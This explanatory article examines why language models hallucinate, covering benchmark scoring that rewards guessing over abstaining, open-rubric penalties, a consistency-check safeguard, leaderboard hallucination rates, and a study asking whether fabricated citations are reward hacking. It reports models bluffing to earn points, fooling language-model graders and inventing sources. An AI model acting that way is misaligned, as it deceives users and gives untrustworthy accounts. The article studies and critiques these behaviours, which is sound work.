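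For example, one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 40. A second model gives the same 60 correct answers but guesses on the other 40 and gets 4 right. The second model scores higher, 64 to 60, although it made 36 errors and the first made none.

Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. Its importance depends on how many tests use this kind of scoring, so they looked at ten benchmarks featured on four popular leaderboards in 2025.

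| How the benchmark is graded | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), Humanity's Last Exam (partly multiple choice) | None |
| A program checks the output | SWE-bench (software repairs), IFEval (following instructions) | None |
| A language model rates the response from 1 to 10 | WildBench (real user chats) | Some |

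Nine of the ten benchmarks grade answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may also favor guessing. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a response that contains a hallucination.

Language models also grade answers on several of the other benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, so a model can earn points by bluffing.

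Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also reports calibration error, but this does not measure hallucination. Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so a model that always stated 0% confidence would have the best possible score if it got every question wrong and the worst if it got every question right.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests would be enough. If a model starts too many replies with "Certainly", a single test for that habit can fix it, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests. But a model that abstains loses points on other tests, so one hallucination benchmark has to compete with all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

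The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes, since developers can train a model with a different reward from the one a leaderboard uses. The most direct evidence comes from the reinforcement learning experiments described earlier, in which models rewarded only for right answers almost stopped abstaining.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the existing benchmarks instead. Each question would include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions, which they call an open rubric. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, an error lose 3 points and "I don't know" earn nothing, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. Several large exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT.

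A question can also give partial credit for abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the same rule on a different scale.

Tests should be explicit about the penalty for wrong answers because no single level of caution is best for every penalty. A cautious model scores higher than one that guesses freely if wrong answers lose many points, but lower if they lose none. When the question states the penalty, a model can decide whether to guess or abstain accordingly.

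Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. They first asked the questions as written, then added an instruction that only right answers would earn credit.

| Response | GPT-5-mini, as written | o4-mini, as written | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
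| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

On the original questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes more than three times as many errors. When both models are told that errors carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. Its earlier abstentions were mostly sensible, since the instruction led it to answer about 62 more questions per 100, and only about 6 of those answers were right.

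### Whether a useful safeguard would pay off

In the main case study of the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined whether developers would have a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

The check cut GPT-5's error rate from about 44% to about 14%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removes about two-thirds of the errors.

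The table gives scores per 100 questions, without the check and then with it. The net score subtracts one point for every error.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
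| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With an open rubric, the check improves every score. In the "told to guess" column, the instructions forbid abstaining, so the method picks the better of the two answers instead. The column therefore shows that a method that adapts to the rule can win under either rule, not that abstaining can ever win on accuracy.

The check also improves net scores when no rule is stated, so subtracting points for errors would alone remove the incentive to reject the check. Stating the penalty makes more difference to models without the check. It raises GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, presumably because the models abstain more when told that errors lose points.

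Stating the penalty doesn't make models cautious enough. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four unaided models did worse than a model that always abstains. The experiment shows that open rubrics would reward developers for reducing hallucination. But it changed only prompts and procedures, so it doesn't show how much models trained for such tests would improve.

### Users, confidence and cost

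Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could therefore do well on open-rubric tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. They suggest that other tests could apply a penalty that suits the situation without stating it, so that the model has to judge how serious an error would be. But test designers would then have to agree on how much harm each kind of error does.

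A partial solution from the 2025 preprint is to put the confidence threshold in the system message, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. A company building a tool for pharmacists could set the threshold at 99%, and one building a trivia game could set it at 20%. This works for products with one purpose but is harder for a general chatbot.

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, objected in a 2025 article for *The Conversation* that users accustomed to confident answers would leave a chatbot that often declined to answer, and that measuring uncertainty for every question would make the service much more expensive to run. The 2026 paper leaves the point about users largely unanswered, because open rubrics change what leaderboards reward but don't affect customers' preferences.

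Abstention rates on SimpleQA probably exaggerate the problem, though. SimpleQA includes obscure questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. Most people ask chatbots about better-known subjects or want help with writing and code, so a model with the same confidence threshold would abstain less often.

Checking each answer separately can be expensive. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their experiment, which covered four models in five settings. That is roughly 3 cents per question in each setting, including three runs of the model. At 100 million questions a day, this would come to $3 million a day. But a company could run the check only where mistakes are expensive, or train the model to abstain without it, which would move most of the cost from running the model to training it.

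### Invented citations as a test of the incentive argument

If training rewards answers that look well supported, it may also reward made-up sources, because a reader who never looks up a reference can't tell whether it's real. Inventing sources for this reason would be "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared this explanation with a simpler one, that models invent references because they haven't learned the real ones.

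Naboulsi wrote 900 questions about US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research, and registered the predictions and most of the analysis before running any model. The questions were of three kinds, with 300 of each:

- **Known:** the relevant work exists and others have cited it often.
- **Obscure:** the work exists, but others have cited it fewer than 50 times.
- **Unanswerable:** the work doesn't exist, so any citation offered for it is false.

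A model can't produce the right citation for an unanswerable question, and it probably hasn't memorized the right citation for an obscure one. If missing knowledge were the only cause of fabrication, the model should fabricate citations about equally often for both kinds of question. Naboulsi predicted that if incentives also mattered, post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure questions.

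The main experiment used three open model families with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each included a base model and versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at the end of post-training. A response counted as a fabrication if it contained at least one false citation, and a response without citations counted as free of fabrication.

On the obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final models. But the odds of fabrication rose about as steeply on the known questions, so the predicted pattern did not appear. With twelve models, the experiment had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had planned for. Adding three models raised this chance to 83%, and the result was again null, with a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

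The overall rise is also hard to interpret. The base models cited something in only 5% to 21% of their responses, compared with 76% to 84% for the final versions, so they had far fewer opportunities to fabricate. Most of the increase occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. Preference training added less, and the last stage added nothing measurable. This is evidence against preference rewards being the main cause, although the people who chose the fine-tuning examples may have favored answers that looked well sourced.

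Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for at least two citations, the share of responses with a fabrication rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. In the three original base models, asking for citations reduced fabrication from 9% to 1%. In a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabrication rose from 48% to 72%, so the reduction doesn't hold for all base models.

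Both explanations fit this result. A model would supply fake sources on request if it had been trained to please careless raters, or if it had learned to follow instructions and had no real sources to give. When another prompt said that expressing uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the models cited something in 32% of their responses, compared with 68% under the plain prompt.

To see what a careless rater might reward, Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the final model's response to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The program was therefore rewarding the number of citations rather than how scholarly they looked.

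A probe trained on the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter model separated the model's fake citations from its real ones with an AUROC of 0.89, even on questions outside the probe's training data. This suggests that the model carries some internal sign of when it is making up a citation. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance, which fits the earlier finding that such signals are specific to one kind of question.

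The measurements have a substantial margin of error. A language model with web search classified citations as real or fake, and Naboulsi checked 150 of them by hand. The pipeline had caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of those it flagged were in fact fabricated. The original plan was to accept every citation that a database lookup confirmed, but only 12 of 20 in a sample were correct, so Naboulsi had the language model review all the confirmed citations too. Asking for citations produced more fabrication than asking for a long answer, by 28 percentage points with this review and 13 without it.

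Naboulsi says that fake citations may be reward hacking, but that the study doesn't prove it. A decisive experiment would train copies of one model with different rewards and compare how often they fabricate citations. The study also included no closed commercial models, so it provides little evidence about the systems most people use.

### How often current models are wrong

The most up-to-date comparison comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark that Jackson and colleagues introduced. The original tested what models could recall across 42 topics. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

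Artificial Analysis defines its "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, including abstentions. It also reports accuracy and a net score, which is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. The error rate is therefore accuracy minus the net score.

The table applies this to results published in 2026. The error rates and most of the hallucination rates are calculated from rounded scores, so they could be off by a point or more.

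| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | about 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | about 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (very high effort) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
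| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 1.1 | at most about 65% | at most 4% | at least about a third | 4% |

News reports give Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2%, consistent with the rounded 4% that Artificial Analysis lists. This is the lowest rate on the benchmark, but the model gets at most about 65% of the questions right, not 96%. The three highest net scores are 67, 65 and 64, all from Claude Fable 5.2 at different settings, so Carbon's cannot be above 64. With so few errors, it would exceed 64 if it got more than about 65% of the questions right. Carbon must therefore leave at least about a third of the questions without a full answer.

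Claude Fable 5.2 gives more right answers than Carbon but also more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. At the benchmark's penalty of 1 point, Fable 5.2 scores higher. At a penalty of 9 points, it would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than never answering. Carbon would score higher than that even if it got only 6% of the questions right.

Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored barely above zero. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead with 13 points and that only four of 40 models had positive scores. The best net score is now 67, even though most models score lower on the current questions than on the original set.

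Memorized test questions probably don't explain this. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions and kept others private. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

A model that has learned very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' original benchmark was 1%, from a model with only about a billion parameters. If such a model got 10% of the questions right, a 1% hallucination rate would mean it left about 89% without a full answer.

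Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy can lower a model's score when it learns something new. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one more question in every hundred and gave it instead of abstaining. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its 12 errors would be divided by the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which subtracts 0.14 points. The model would be more useful and make no new errors, but its index score would fall. The net score avoids this problem because every additional right answer raises it.

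Companies have begun to report such measures themselves. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, uses a net score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. They consider this arguably better than accuracy alone, but say its 50% confidence threshold won't suit every use.

### Similar accuracy, different error rates

Models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different error rates. In results that Artificial Analysis published in early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 1 fewer right answer and 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld 19 of its answers at random, it would have lost about 11 right answers and avoided about 8 wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro must therefore be much better than chance at choosing when to abstain.

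GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark when Artificial Analysis listed it in spring 2026. For every 100 questions, it got two more right than Gemini 3.1 Pro but also 15 more wrong. Model size doesn't explain such gaps, since The Decoder reports that larger models tended to be more accurate but didn't have consistently lower hallucination rates.

A model can hallucinate less without getting fewer answers right. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. Because Astra also left fewer questions without a correct answer, it must have given at least about 45% fewer wrong answers.

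The most likely explanation for the difference between the two Gemini models is that Google changed the post-training, because knowledge gained in pretraining should mainly affect accuracy. If so, Gemini 3 Pro was giving many answers that a similar model could have recognized as doubtful, which would support the view that training can remove many of the remaining errors.

But the comparison can't establish this. The two models may have learned different facts even though they got about the same number of questions right, and Google may have changed the pretraining data, the amount of reasoning or several other things at once. GPT-6 Astra's higher accuracy makes it even harder to separate better knowledge from better judgment about when to answer. An experiment would need to start from one base model and vary only the post-training, as the small-model studies of abstention rewards did.

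The results are also weak evidence of what is ultimately possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets few wrong on this test, but that doesn't show how it would behave on long answers.

### What web search changes

AA-Omniscience measures recall, but many products let the model look things up. Search supplies facts that the model never learned or that it stored poorly, so it should reduce both errors and abstentions.

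Google DeepMind (2025) tested models with and without search on FACTS, its set of factuality benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the questions that allow search, and 35% lower on those that test recall alone. If the error rate is 100% minus accuracy, as is common on such leaderboards, it counts abstentions as errors, so these figures don't show how many fewer false statements the model made. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall FACTS score, at only 68.8%.

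Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models score substantially higher with search than without it, and therefore recommends that journalists use tools with web access. It also reports that FACTS measures accuracy both on all questions and on only those a model attempts, which helps identify models that score well by guessing. In those results, GPT models' answers tended to be more precise and Gemini models' more complete. That pattern did not last, as GPT-5.5 later made many more errors on AA-Omniscience than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

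FACTS Search and FACTS Parametric, the recall test, use different questions, so the gap between scores on the two does not isolate the effect of search. A better test would ask the same model the same questions with search on and off, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Search doesn't eliminate errors, even when the right documents are available. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that search a database before answering. The tool may miss the right case in the database, or the model may misread a case it finds.

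A search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the proof that guessing scores better than abstaining applies to any model. If a search for someone's birthday finds nothing and the test gives no credit for "I don't know", the model still has a better expected score if it names a date.
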